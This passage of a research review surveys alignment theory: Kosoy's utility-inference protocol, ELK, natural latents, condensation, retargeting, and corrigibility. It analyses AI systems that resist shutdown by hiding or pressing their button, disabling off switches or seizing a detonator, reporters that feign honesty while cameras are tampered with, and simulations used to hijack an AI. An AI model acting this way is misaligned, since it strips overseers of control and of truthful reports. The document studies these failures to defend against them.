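Kosoy claims that it does, at least for strongly agentic systems. The claim can be tested on the operator whose policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Suppose that "keep the home tidy" takes 200 bits, and that ξ favours simple policies, giving a policy with an n-bit description a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose also that ξ gives a total probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ to policies that keep the home at least as tidy as the operator does.

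| What the operator wants | g, in bits | K(U), in bits | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tidy home | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| An untidy home | About 0 | About 200 | About −200 |
| Nothing | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| To do exactly what they do | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 0 |

The sensible explanation scores far higher than the others. The anti-rational explanation scores poorly because nearly any policy would make the home at least as untidy as this operator's does. The fixed-habit explanation scores nothing because it assumes the operator wants nothing, which every policy satisfies. The contrived wish is hard for other policies to match, but its length lowers its score by at least as much as this raises it.

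The choice of ξ matters a great deal. A reader of one summary of the protocol pointed out that if ξ made all sequences of actions equally likely, the chance of matching the operator exactly over a million yes-or-no choices would be 2^(−1,000,000). The contrived wish would then score about 999,000 bits and could easily beat the sensible one. A distribution that favours simple policies avoids this. Kosoy's 2023 version of the measure, ADAM, has a similar safeguard, since a policy's score can't exceed the length of its shortest description by more than a small amount.

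So the formula succeeds where simplicity alone fails, but it doesn't contradict the impossibility result. Armstrong and Mindermann judged explanations by fit and simplicity. Kosoy also gives credit for competence, which assumes that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it is very plausible, and it is short and general, unlike a catalogue of human biases.

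It is less clear whether the formula can separate wishes from mistakes in people who are fairly competent. Suppose the operator also drops their coat on the floor every evening, a habit that takes 20 bits to describe. If they want a tidy home and the coat is a lapse, the score is still 600 − 200 = 400. If they want a tidy home with a coat on the floor, the goal takes about 20 bits more to state, but a policy that satisfies it also takes about 20 bits more, so the score is 620 − 220 = 400 again. A helpful robot would hang up the coat in the first case and leave it alone in the second. This calculation is rough, and details could favour either interpretation, but nothing in the formula makes them favour the correct one.

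Kosoy accepts that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and has suggested settling the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously. She expects to recover a utility function more or less perfectly only in the limit of a perfect agent. But a perfect agent would leave the AI nothing to improve, and with an imperfect one, errors in the inference might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater skill. It is also unsettled whether even a perfect agent's behaviour determines its utility function. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must be essentially equivalent. A later note on the page marks the conjecture as false in that form, though other versions might be true.

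The lead over the contrived wish is also limited, because one way to satisfy a goal is to attach a description of it to a general planning program. If that program takes 400 bits, no simple goal can score much above 400, however well the operator pursues it. In a small world with simple rules, a program that tries every option might take only a few lines, and the lead would shrink to a few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows such worlds. Kosoy's answer therefore works best where competence is hard to program, or with a measure of complexity that also counts computing time. She intends to replace the present measure with one that accounts for limited computing power.

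### Finding the wrong operators

Everything so far assumes that the AI has identified the right person. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that the AI might serve the wrong agent, such as a fly, if there are other agents in the room or the threshold for agency is wrong. It leaves the reader to work out how to extend the approach from one user to a group.

The boundary of a person is also unclear. Their inputs might be the light on their retinas or the signals entering the cortex, and their inner monologue might count as input, output or neither. Kosoy hopes the agency measure will find the boundary by itself, but doesn't know how this would turn out for humans. The earlier version of the protocol also needed a way to tell humans from animals and other AI systems, and she had no concrete plan for building one.

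The definition of a precursor also has a gap. It depends on what would have happened if the engineer had left the computer off. But if a hypothesis already states that the engineer switched it on, supposing otherwise produces a contradiction and the test gives no usable answer. The AI could therefore fail to identify the people who certainly created it. To fix this, Kosoy suggests also testing slightly vaguer versions of each hypothesis.

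### Hypotheses that serve someone else

A stranger difficulty comes from agents that exist only in some of the AI's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel imagine an AI called Kappa, which reasons like AIXI, and a superintelligent agent called Mu in a hypothetical universe. To influence the real world, Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings and makes Kappa's inputs very easy to locate in the simulation. The true hypothesis needs extra bits to specify where Kappa's camera is in a vast physical universe. If it needs 50 more bits than the simulation hypothesis, Kappa will consider the simulation about 10¹⁵ times more likely. Mu can then choose when to make the simulation depart from reality, so that Kappa takes an irreversible step in Mu's favour.

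This sounds far-fetched, and nobody has observed it, but it matters to anyone who wants a proof, because an agent that considers every computable world will have such worlds among its hypotheses. Kosoy also treats it as a model of learned objectives more generally. If an AI plans by consulting its hypotheses, any other agent can control its actions only through a hypothesis.

Her answer relies on a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. Since Kappa watches its user closely, anyone who simulates Kappa's surroundings well enough to fool it must also simulate the user. The user should then take the possibility of a simulation as seriously as Kappa does. Kappa might still be wrong, but only in ways its user would also have been, so it would be acting on the user's behalf.

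Nobody has proved the conjecture. It would apply to human users only if humans are physicalist agents, which Kosoy considers unclear. A crude simulation of the user might also fool the AI without containing anyone the user would recognise as themselves. Another objection is that a practical system would update its hypotheses by complicated shortcuts, and a learned objective could arise in those shortcuts rather than in a hypothesis. Kosoy replies that the AI would use an algorithm that has been proved, or is at least conjectured on good grounds, to converge on the right hypothesis. Such an algorithm would meet the objection, but none exists yet.

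### People who don't have one set of wishes

The protocol assumes that the user has a utility function to find. Kosoy defends this assumption against the objection that humans are too inconsistent. She argues that calling an AI "safe" or "good" already treats people as having values, so anyone who asks for an aligned system has accepted the approximation. She compares the approximation to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If a person is really several agents, or wants different things at different times, those agents may cooperate so well that they behave like one. If not, researchers can extend the theory once they understand the simple case.

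This is a good reason to start with the simple case, but the comparison with the sun understates the problem. Uncertainty about the sun's edge shifts its centre too little to affect a planet's orbit, whereas the two readings of the coat on the floor call for opposite actions. How much an approximation matters depends on what a system does with it, and this system would optimise the approximation as hard as it could.

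### Progress since 2023

The mathematics of the original theory required that running more computations could never make the world worse. This conflicts with human preferences, because it implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome and that creating another world, however miserable, is never bad on balance.

Ogren published a repair in April 2025, using mathematics by Kosoy, to whom he is married. The new bridge transform assumes, roughly, that a program doesn't run unless a hypothesis gives a reason why it must. Ogren proves that the transform always produces a valid hypothesis under the theory's rules, and that it can produce every valid hypothesis. An AI could use it to represent wishes for some things not to happen. One drawback is that ruling out possibilities in the input can now add new ones to the output. Kosoy also thinks that an agent can learn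 that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, so guarantees about preventing something may be harder to get than guarantees about achieving it.

According to Ogren, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents, with bounds on how much such an agent loses before it has learned enough to act well. Kosoy announced two papers in 2025 that bear on learning more generally. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (April) extends a general method for deriving such bounds to agents that use sets of probabilities. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (June) grew out of the search for a language of hypotheses rich enough to describe the world but practical to compute with. Shortly before the paper appeared, Kosoy described that problem as very much open. *Stringological sequence prediction I* followed in April 2026 and deals with prediction, which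 an agent needs before it can plan.

These results cover the early steps of the protocol, in which an agent represents the world and learns about it. Finding the user and inferring their utility function still depend on the agency measure, and in 2023 Kosoy knew little about that measure beyond a few easily checked properties. No program can calculate K(U) in general. Even for a small number of fully predictable worlds, finding a nearly optimal policy is intractable if some actions are irreversible.

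Kosoy replies that the protocol specifies what an AI should maximise, not how it should calculate it. Efficient learning algorithms already approach the ideal in simple settings without tracking every hypothesis, and she hopes that one will do the same here. She plans to prove alignment first for a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and then to replace those assumptions step by step. An intermediate goal is a design that people could conceivably build if all other AI progress stopped and they had a hundred years.

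## Whether a goal in human concepts can be located in an AI's world-model

Suppose the robot's makers learn that its operators want, above all, for everyone in the house to be content. Contentment is a human concept, and the world-model the robot learned in training may divide up the house in ways that match no human word. Someone still has to find out which part of that model, if any, represents contentment. Kosoy's protocol avoids this problem by describing every goal in terms of the computations that the universe runs, but nobody has built a system whose world-model is expressed in those terms.

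### Goals that outlive their world-model

A system can have this problem even with its own goal. Imagine an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a set temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so the utility function no longer has anything to apply to. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its world-model can represent.

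One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal by the agent's own observations, which keep their form when the model changes. AIXI does this with its reward signal, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent whose goal depends on a signal may tamper with it.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model. The agent looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the expected value of U after translation. To choose φ, the agent pairs it with a map from old states to new ones and checks how well each model can stand in for the other. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares this with its prediction without translation. It chooses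 the pair of maps that minimises the total mismatch, for sensor readings as well as states.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched the new ends with the old ones, so the agent still wants the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The map sent the new middle square to the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half each. If the agent had wanted the third old square instead, it would now value the fourth new square at 1 and the new middle square at about 0.5, and nothing in the corridor's structure shows whether the agent's designer would have agreed with those values.

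De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the search is impractical for large ones. It also starts from a model that programmers understood well enough to write a utility function for, and the makers of a trained network have no such model.

### Values that refer to someone else's model

Operators don't have a written utility function either, and the model their wishes refer to is in their heads. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's own world-models. People's wishes are mostly about things like friends, trees and cars, which they infer from the light that reaches their eyes, and not about the light itself. They also want these things to actually be a certain way, not just to seem so. Yet a complete physical description of the world wouldn't list friends or trees,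 and some of the things people care about may not exist. If someone wants the ghosts in their house to be happy, it is unclear what an AI system that knows there are no ghosts should do.

Wentworth shows how easily a system could misjudge a person's preferences. Suppose it shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks which world they prefer. In some worlds a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but few of the pictures show it, because the system hasn't yet learned that it matters. The person gives a low rank only to the worlds in which mass graves reach the news, so the system may conclude that they prefer genocides to go unreported.

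Asking people to rank the system's actions instead of the results doesn't solve this, because people can't foresee everything an action will lead to. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

Watching what people do is no better, even if they never make the mistakes that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann. A perfectly rational person acts on estimates of the things they care about, so their actions reveal nothing about the errors in those estimates. They may also care about the happiness of strangers they can never affect, and their choices can't show this.

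A system that wants to help may therefore predict wrongly if it plans with the human's model, but its own model may lack the variables that the human's values depend on. Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the task of matching the latent variables in one model to the world or to another model. He thinks this is the main conceptual barrier to alignment, and that the difficulty lies in the matching itself rather than in anything special about values.

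He also thinks the problem often has a solution. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different mind could notice the same pattern, because noticing it improves predictions.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, posed a narrower problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). A diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and an AI system is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others end with someone tampering with the cameras so that the diamond seems to be there when it isn't. The predictor's internal state may contain information about the tampering even though nothing in the predicted pictures shows it.

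The operators would like to train a second component, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can only train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. At least two reporters would score perfectly on those cases:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
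- A human simulator takes the predicted pictures, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that.

The reporters disagree only when a person looking at the pictures would be wrong. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes both reporters using two networks of variables linked by probabilities, one for the AI system and one for the human. Both reporters translate the observations correctly from one network to the other. The human simulator then fills in everything unseen by reasoning in the human's network. ARC worries that a search for any translation that works will find the human simulator, since nobody knows how to specify the direct translator.

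The vault example leaves out part of what makes the pointers problem hard. Everyone agrees that the diamond exists and has a definite location, and the operators can say exactly which fact they want to know. They don't have to translate a whole utility function, as de Blanc's agent does, or worry, as Wentworth's ghost-lover should, that their words refer to nothing. Even so, ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the AI will answer honestly.

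ARC offered prizes for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that received an honourable mention. The strategy compares two worlds with identical pictures, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so trainers could reward reporters that answer differently. But a reporter could earn that reward by tracking some irrelevant difference between the worlds. ARC later looked for a way to avoid translation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes studying how the predictor normally comes to predict pictures of a safe diamond, and raising an alarm when it predicts them in some other way.

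### Natural latents

Translation would be much easier if different minds that model the same world had to share certain concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem in *Natural Latents* about when they must. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). To anyone who knows Λ, one part reveals nothing more about the other.
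- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X) is the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain for someone who knows X.

Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to all outcomes of X₁ and X₂, but may each use a different latent variable to explain them. Each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation, meaning it fully accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. The theorem is that Alice can be certain her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

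X₁ and X₂ share information only through what Bob's latent variables represent. If each part alone determines Alice's variable, that variable is part of the shared information, so Bob's latent variables determine it too. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, so it satisfies redundancy.

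The result still holds approximately if its conditions hold only approximately. If Bob's variables fall short of mediation by ε bits, and each part leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variables leave at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about hers.

For example, a room might be cold or warm with equal probability and contain 20 thermometers, each of which is right 90 per cent of the time. Alice has a latent variable for the temperature. Given the temperature, the readings are independent, so mediation holds exactly. How closely redundancy holds depends on how she divides the thermometers into groups.

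| Thermometers in each part | Uncertainty one part leaves (δ) | Bound on Bob's uncertainty (2δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits | 0.086 bits |
| 10 | 0.0027 bits | 0.0054 bits |

The temperature holds only 1 bit of information, so a bound of 0.94 bits is nearly useless and a bound of 0.0054 bits is excellent. Bob may never have thought about temperature, and his model might instead track the speed of every molecule in the air. As long as the model fully explains why the two groups of ten thermometers tend to agree, it contains the answer to Alice's question. If Alice's latent variable also included the colour of the walls, mediation would still hold, but the thermometer readings would carry no information about the colour, and Bob's model might leave it out.

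Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. Whether most flips are heads is almost always the same for both batches. Seeing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem's upper bound on this uncertainty is about 0.12 bits.

### What the theorem leaves to be done

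Not every pair of parts has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from either part alone and accounts for everything the parts have in common. Gas in a container comes close, because its temperature can be measured from a small region and collisions soon erase nearly everything else that distant regions share. It is much less clear whether contentment comes close. If the operators smile in both the kitchen and the hall, the smiles may reflect politeness rather than contentment.

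The agents must also make the same predictions about the two parts, though they can disagree about everything else. But a highly capable system will predict many things better than its operators do, and those may be the things the operators most need translated.

The vault is a harder test. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond, and on one night in a hundred a thief takes it and makes both cameras show a false picture of it. Whether the pictures show a diamond can be determined from either camera alone, and it accounts for everything the two cameras have in common, so it is the natural latent over them. Whether the diamond is actually there isn't a natural latent over them, because neither camera reveals the theft. Alice would have to include some part of the world where the theft leaves a trace, such as a scale under the diamond.

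Measuring errors in bits also conceals rare disasters. If the diamond is stolen on one night in a hundred, the uncertainty about whether it is safe is only about 0.08 bits. A translation that reports "safe" every night would therefore satisfy a guarantee to within 0.1 bits.

Finally, the theorem shows that Bob's variables contain the information, but it doesn't show where. If he stores the speed of every molecule, the temperature is a function of those speeds, but someone has to know which function to calculate. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

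In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's earlier research on natural abstractions, the wider idea behind natural latents. They objected that several of its central claims lacked an exact statement or a proof, and that there had been few experiments. The 2025 theorem partly answers the objection about proofs. It doesn't show that the concepts that matter for alignment satisfy its conditions, which needs to be tested by experiment.

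### Condensation

A single latent variable between two parts is also a simplified picture of how people think, since they use many concepts at once, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski explains it in *Condensation* by imagining an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks.

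Each notebook's labels list the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. Ordinary compression would put all the information into one short block, which a clerk would have to unpack in full to answer any question. Condensation favours storing information that several questions share in a separate notebook.

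*Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, either animals or tools, and then each of three words is one of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Knowing one word takes 2 bits. Two words contain only 3 bits of information between them, but if each word has its own notebook, the clerk reads 4 bits to answer a question about both, because the topic is read twice. If the topic has a separate notebook with all three labels, the clerk reads only 3 bits, 1 for the topic and 1 for each word. Every other question also takes the fewest bits possible. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation.

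His main theorem is that any two systems of notebooks that come close enough to the minimum for every question must approximately correspond. The theorem matches each concept only in combination with all the broader concepts that bear on it, so two systems may still divide the information differently among their levels. A natural latent is like a system with one shared notebook. Condensation adds narrower concepts, a record of what each concept is about, and a reason for separating them. For example, an operator's contentment could be a separate concept, narrower than facts about the whole household and broader than facts about one facial expression.

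The theorem assumes, however, that both systems must answer the same questions. People and an AI system may need to know very different things about a house, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect them to form the same concepts. Demski adds that a perfect condensation doesn't always exist, even approximately, and that the theory counts the text a clerk reads but not the work of reasoning from it. The rule for fetching notebooks also seems artificial to him, justified mainly by the results it leads to.

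The open problems listed in *Research directions in condensation* include finding examples less artificial than dice and coins. Concepts of similar size are one difficulty. For example, someone looking at a picture of a tree might want separate concepts for the tree's position and the shape of a large branch. The available theorem matches concepts one to one only if the tree can be located without looking at the branch, which may not be possible if the branch is a large part of the tree.

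### Finding the search and changing its target

If an AI system does contain the right concept, Wentworth proposes using it by "retargeting the search". Inspectors would look inside the trained system for the process that searches for good plans and for the concept they want it to serve, then rewire the system so that the search aims at that concept. The target could be human values or something more modest, such as what the operators intend. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), by Wentworth and Lorell, still gives this as the last step of their typical plan.

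The step is necessary because, as Soares and Fallenstein pointed out, a system can understand a goal without adopting it. A robot could have a perfect concept of contentment and use it only to predict when its operators will leave the house.

A good deal has to be true for the plan to work:

- The world-model contains a concept that matches the intended target closely enough to withstand strong optimisation.
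- Inspectors can find that concept and distinguish it from its neighbours, such as what a person would believe after seeing the pictures.
- The system chooses its actions by a general search that takes a target as an input.
- The new target controls everything important that the system does, and later learning doesn't undo the change or alter what the concept refers to.
- The system does no serious harm before it has learned the concept.

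The evidence for shared concepts is encouraging but indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have nearly the right concepts before they hear the words. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise. Engineers can also merge separately trained networks, and research by Huh and colleagues in 2024 suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. None of this evidence covers a concept as complicated as what someone wants. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that even if a network contains concepts corresponding to what people care about, those concepts could be very fuzzy.

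Finding concepts is harder than showing that they exist. *Elementary Condensation* applied Eisenstat's measure to small language models, including GPT-2 small, and compared several ways of extracting concepts from their internal activity. One was the sparse autoencoder, which describes the activity with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder came 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories.

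The autoencoder did worse than a standard statistical method on a task in which the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first. Limited to four features, the autoencoder used them on four particular words, while the standard method drew broader distinctions and captured more of the fact. An inspector who relied on the autoencoder might find dozens of fragments where the network has one concept. The experiment didn't test the theorem's central prediction, that two good representations will agree.

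In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, it often planned the rhyming word before it began a line. When they replaced its representation of the planned word, "rabbit", with "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". This is a kind of retargeting, since the rest of the process adapted to the new end point. But the target was one word and lasted for one line. The evidence is weaker for goals that govern a model's conduct in general. In the audits of models with planted behaviours, tools that read internal activity did not reliably help.

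### Whether there is a search to find

Many critics doubt that a capable system will have one general search process. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it has to start with a few good candidates, and most of its skill may lie in the heuristics that generate them. Those heuristics can be specific to one goal. The chess program Stockfish searches, but it relies on specialised rules for judging who is winning and can look up some endings in a table. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its rules would give the wrong evaluations and the table would be useless.

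Supporters reply that a general problem-solver must be able to work on any subproblem that comes up, and that it can invent shortcuts as it goes or use ones that suit almost any problem. People can also imagine having a different goal and plan for it quite well, which suggests that their ability to plan is separate from what they want.

A reader commenting on *The Plan − 2025 Update* accepts this for about ten minutes at a time but not for a lifetime. Suppose an editor could alter the brain of a person alone on a well-supplied island so that the person spent much of the next 50 years on one problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person would ask why they were doing it. The editor could try to remove the habit of asking such questions, but solving a hard problem requires asking open-ended questions about what is worth doing next. The reader thinks that values are spread throughout a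 mind and that replacing them may be about as hard as building a new mind.

This is a serious objection to editing a person, but an AI system may be built differently. Its developers could design a general search with a separate place for the target, and the plan would then need only the right concept to put there. They would have to accept that design even if trained systems without it were more capable, which raises the old disagreement over whether to build principled or messy systems.

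There is also the practical objection that retargeting gets nothing from partial understanding, since it needs the whole concept and the whole search. Other methods for supervising AI systems can use imperfect tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, one could point out that the other's internal activity concerns dangerous germs, which would help the judge even if nobody understood the rest.

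### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

Temperature is a favourable case because physics makes it useful to anyone who wants to predict how a gas behaves. Another reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" are different. These concepts may be natural for people only because of how human minds work, and an AI system with a different kind of mind would have less reason to form them.

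A partial reply is that people are part of the world the system has to predict. Whether two people love each other helps to explain what they do at home, what they write and how they behave when one of them is ill. If love accounts for what these parts of their lives have in common, and each part reveals whether they love each other, then any system that explains the connection between the parts equally well must contain that information, even if the system can't love anyone.

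That reply covers the use of "love" to predict behaviour, but not how people would extend the word to cases they have never met, such as devotion to a machine. A powerful system would rely on the concept most in those cases. According to the same reader, how people's values will develop as they learn and reflect depends heavily on the structure of their minds. The target would then have to be indirect, such as "what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer". The reader doubts that a system would form this concept unless someone taught it, or that anyone would know how to aim a search at it.

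A system with a humanlike mind might have human concepts. Another commenter points out that this would not make the concepts any easier to locate, and that a good outcome requires someone to be able to locate them.

### What Wentworth says is missing

In their December 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as partial progress, with the next step still unknown. They divide the remaining work according to whether it starts from the world or from the mind.

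Researchers who start from the world ask which features of physical systems make some concepts better suited to them than others. In a gas, collisions amplify every small uncertainty until only a few quantities, such as the total energy, are useful for prediction. Natural latents identify which information carries over from one part of a system to another, but they don't settle how best to represent it. They also give little guidance on the laws that relate high-level quantities, such as the laws of electric circuits. A robot that plans for its operators' contentment would need such laws to predict how its actions will change their state. No one knows in general how to go from a high-level description back to a realistic example of the details, either.

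Researchers starting from the mind would study how networks come to represent patterns in their data, then identify the concepts in trained networks without knowing in advance what to look for. Wentworth and Lorell consider this approach much less developed. They think singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings, is probably a necessary foundation but doesn't answer the main question. A commenter adds that the basic theory describes a learner that weighs every possible setting, whereas real training moves in small steps and may never reach a solution that has no easy path to it.

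Some readers think the project relies too much on a few clean examples. One compares asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. Wentworth and Lorell answer that engineering usually works well where a sound theory has already narrowed the options, and that they can check their mathematics against ordinary physical systems as they go. Those checks can show whether the theory correctly identifies temperature in a gas or wires in a circuit, but not whether it would identify contentment in a household.

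## Whether deference is an easier target than values

A robot might not need a precise concept of contentment if its operators could stop or change it whenever they weren't content. It would have to let them do so and not work against them. This property, called corrigibility, seems much easier to specify than everything the operators value. Christiano relied on it when he argued that a roughly helpful system could be good enough. Other researchers have tried to define corrigibility mathematically and prove that a system has it.

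### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must preserve the programmers' control as it changes itself or builds new systems. They then studied a small part of the problem, how to give a system a shutdown button that it neither presses nor tries to stop its programmers from using.

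In their model, the programmers write a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The obvious design follows U_N until someone presses the button and U_S afterwards. Suppose the cleaning robot expects a utility of 10 from a normal day and 2 from shutting down, and the chance that someone will press the button is 50%. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 6. If it hides the button, losing 1 in cleaning time, it expects 9, so it hides the button. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 would give the robot a reason to press the button itself, or to behave badly enough that someone else presses it.

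The proposed remedy was to make the system indifferent. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator unless it didn't care about the explosion. In Soares and colleagues' version, a₁ is what the robot does before anyone decides about the button, and its utility is

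- U_N, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + f(a₁), if somebody does, where f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

The correction f is the utility the robot would have expected from normal operation minus the utility it expects from shutting down. In the example f is 10 − 2 = 8, and adding it makes shutting down worth 10, the same as normal operation. The robot leaves the button alone because that gives 10, while hiding it gives 9. If someone presses the button, the robot can no longer affect f, so it does what U_S rewards, which is shutting down.

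Before that, the robot acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, which leads to two failures. Suppose it builds a small helper robot and would need an extra minute to connect the helper to the button. It won't spend the minute, however low U_S is for a shutdown that leaves the helper running, because f offsets any loss under U_S.

The other failure is that the formula can reward a robot for getting its button pressed when things go badly. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A robot that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal operation, given no press, is 10. The formula also assigns 10 when the arm presses the button, so the robot builds the arm. A robot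 that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues thought a better treatment of counterfactuals might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the problem with the helper, because indifference works by compensating the robot for a bad shutdown. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define for a system that is partway through constructing a building, since stopping abruptly could endanger people nearby.

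### A robot that is unsure what people want

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts indifference with an approach in which the system is uncertain about its own reward, so it treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this gives a robot a reason not to disable its off switch.

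Suppose the robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 to the operator if the papers are rubbish and −10 if she needs them. She knows which, but the robot doesn't. It can throw them out without asking, ask her first, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it asks, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

If the robot is 60 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for her decision and she never errs, it throws out only rubbish, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her mistakes reduce the value of waiting, and the more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes to make acting at once the better choice.

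| Chance that the operator errs | Waiting, robot 60% sure | Acting, robot 60% sure | Waiting, robot 95% sure | Acting, robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 3% | 5.7 | 2 | 9.2 | 9 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 45% | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

In this example, the robot waits as long as the operator is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is certain it is right waits only for an operator who is never wrong.

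More generally, let U be the value of the action and π(U) the probability that the operator allows it. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the operator is rational, and is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also examine an operator who makes costly mistakes less often than trivial ones. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

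Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction),

where a correction means that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. The second is what her corrections would cost if they were as random as lightning. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model: if the human's rationality is limited, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch.

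This deference is conditional, and sometimes the condition is sensible. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But designers can't just add uncertainty to make the robot defer more, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can't choose useful actions to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes the same trade-off. The robot also has a reason to defer only while the operator knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn her preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn them, and then decide for itself.

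### When the robot's doubts are the wrong ones

The robot's uncertainty helps only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Soares and colleagues describe a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

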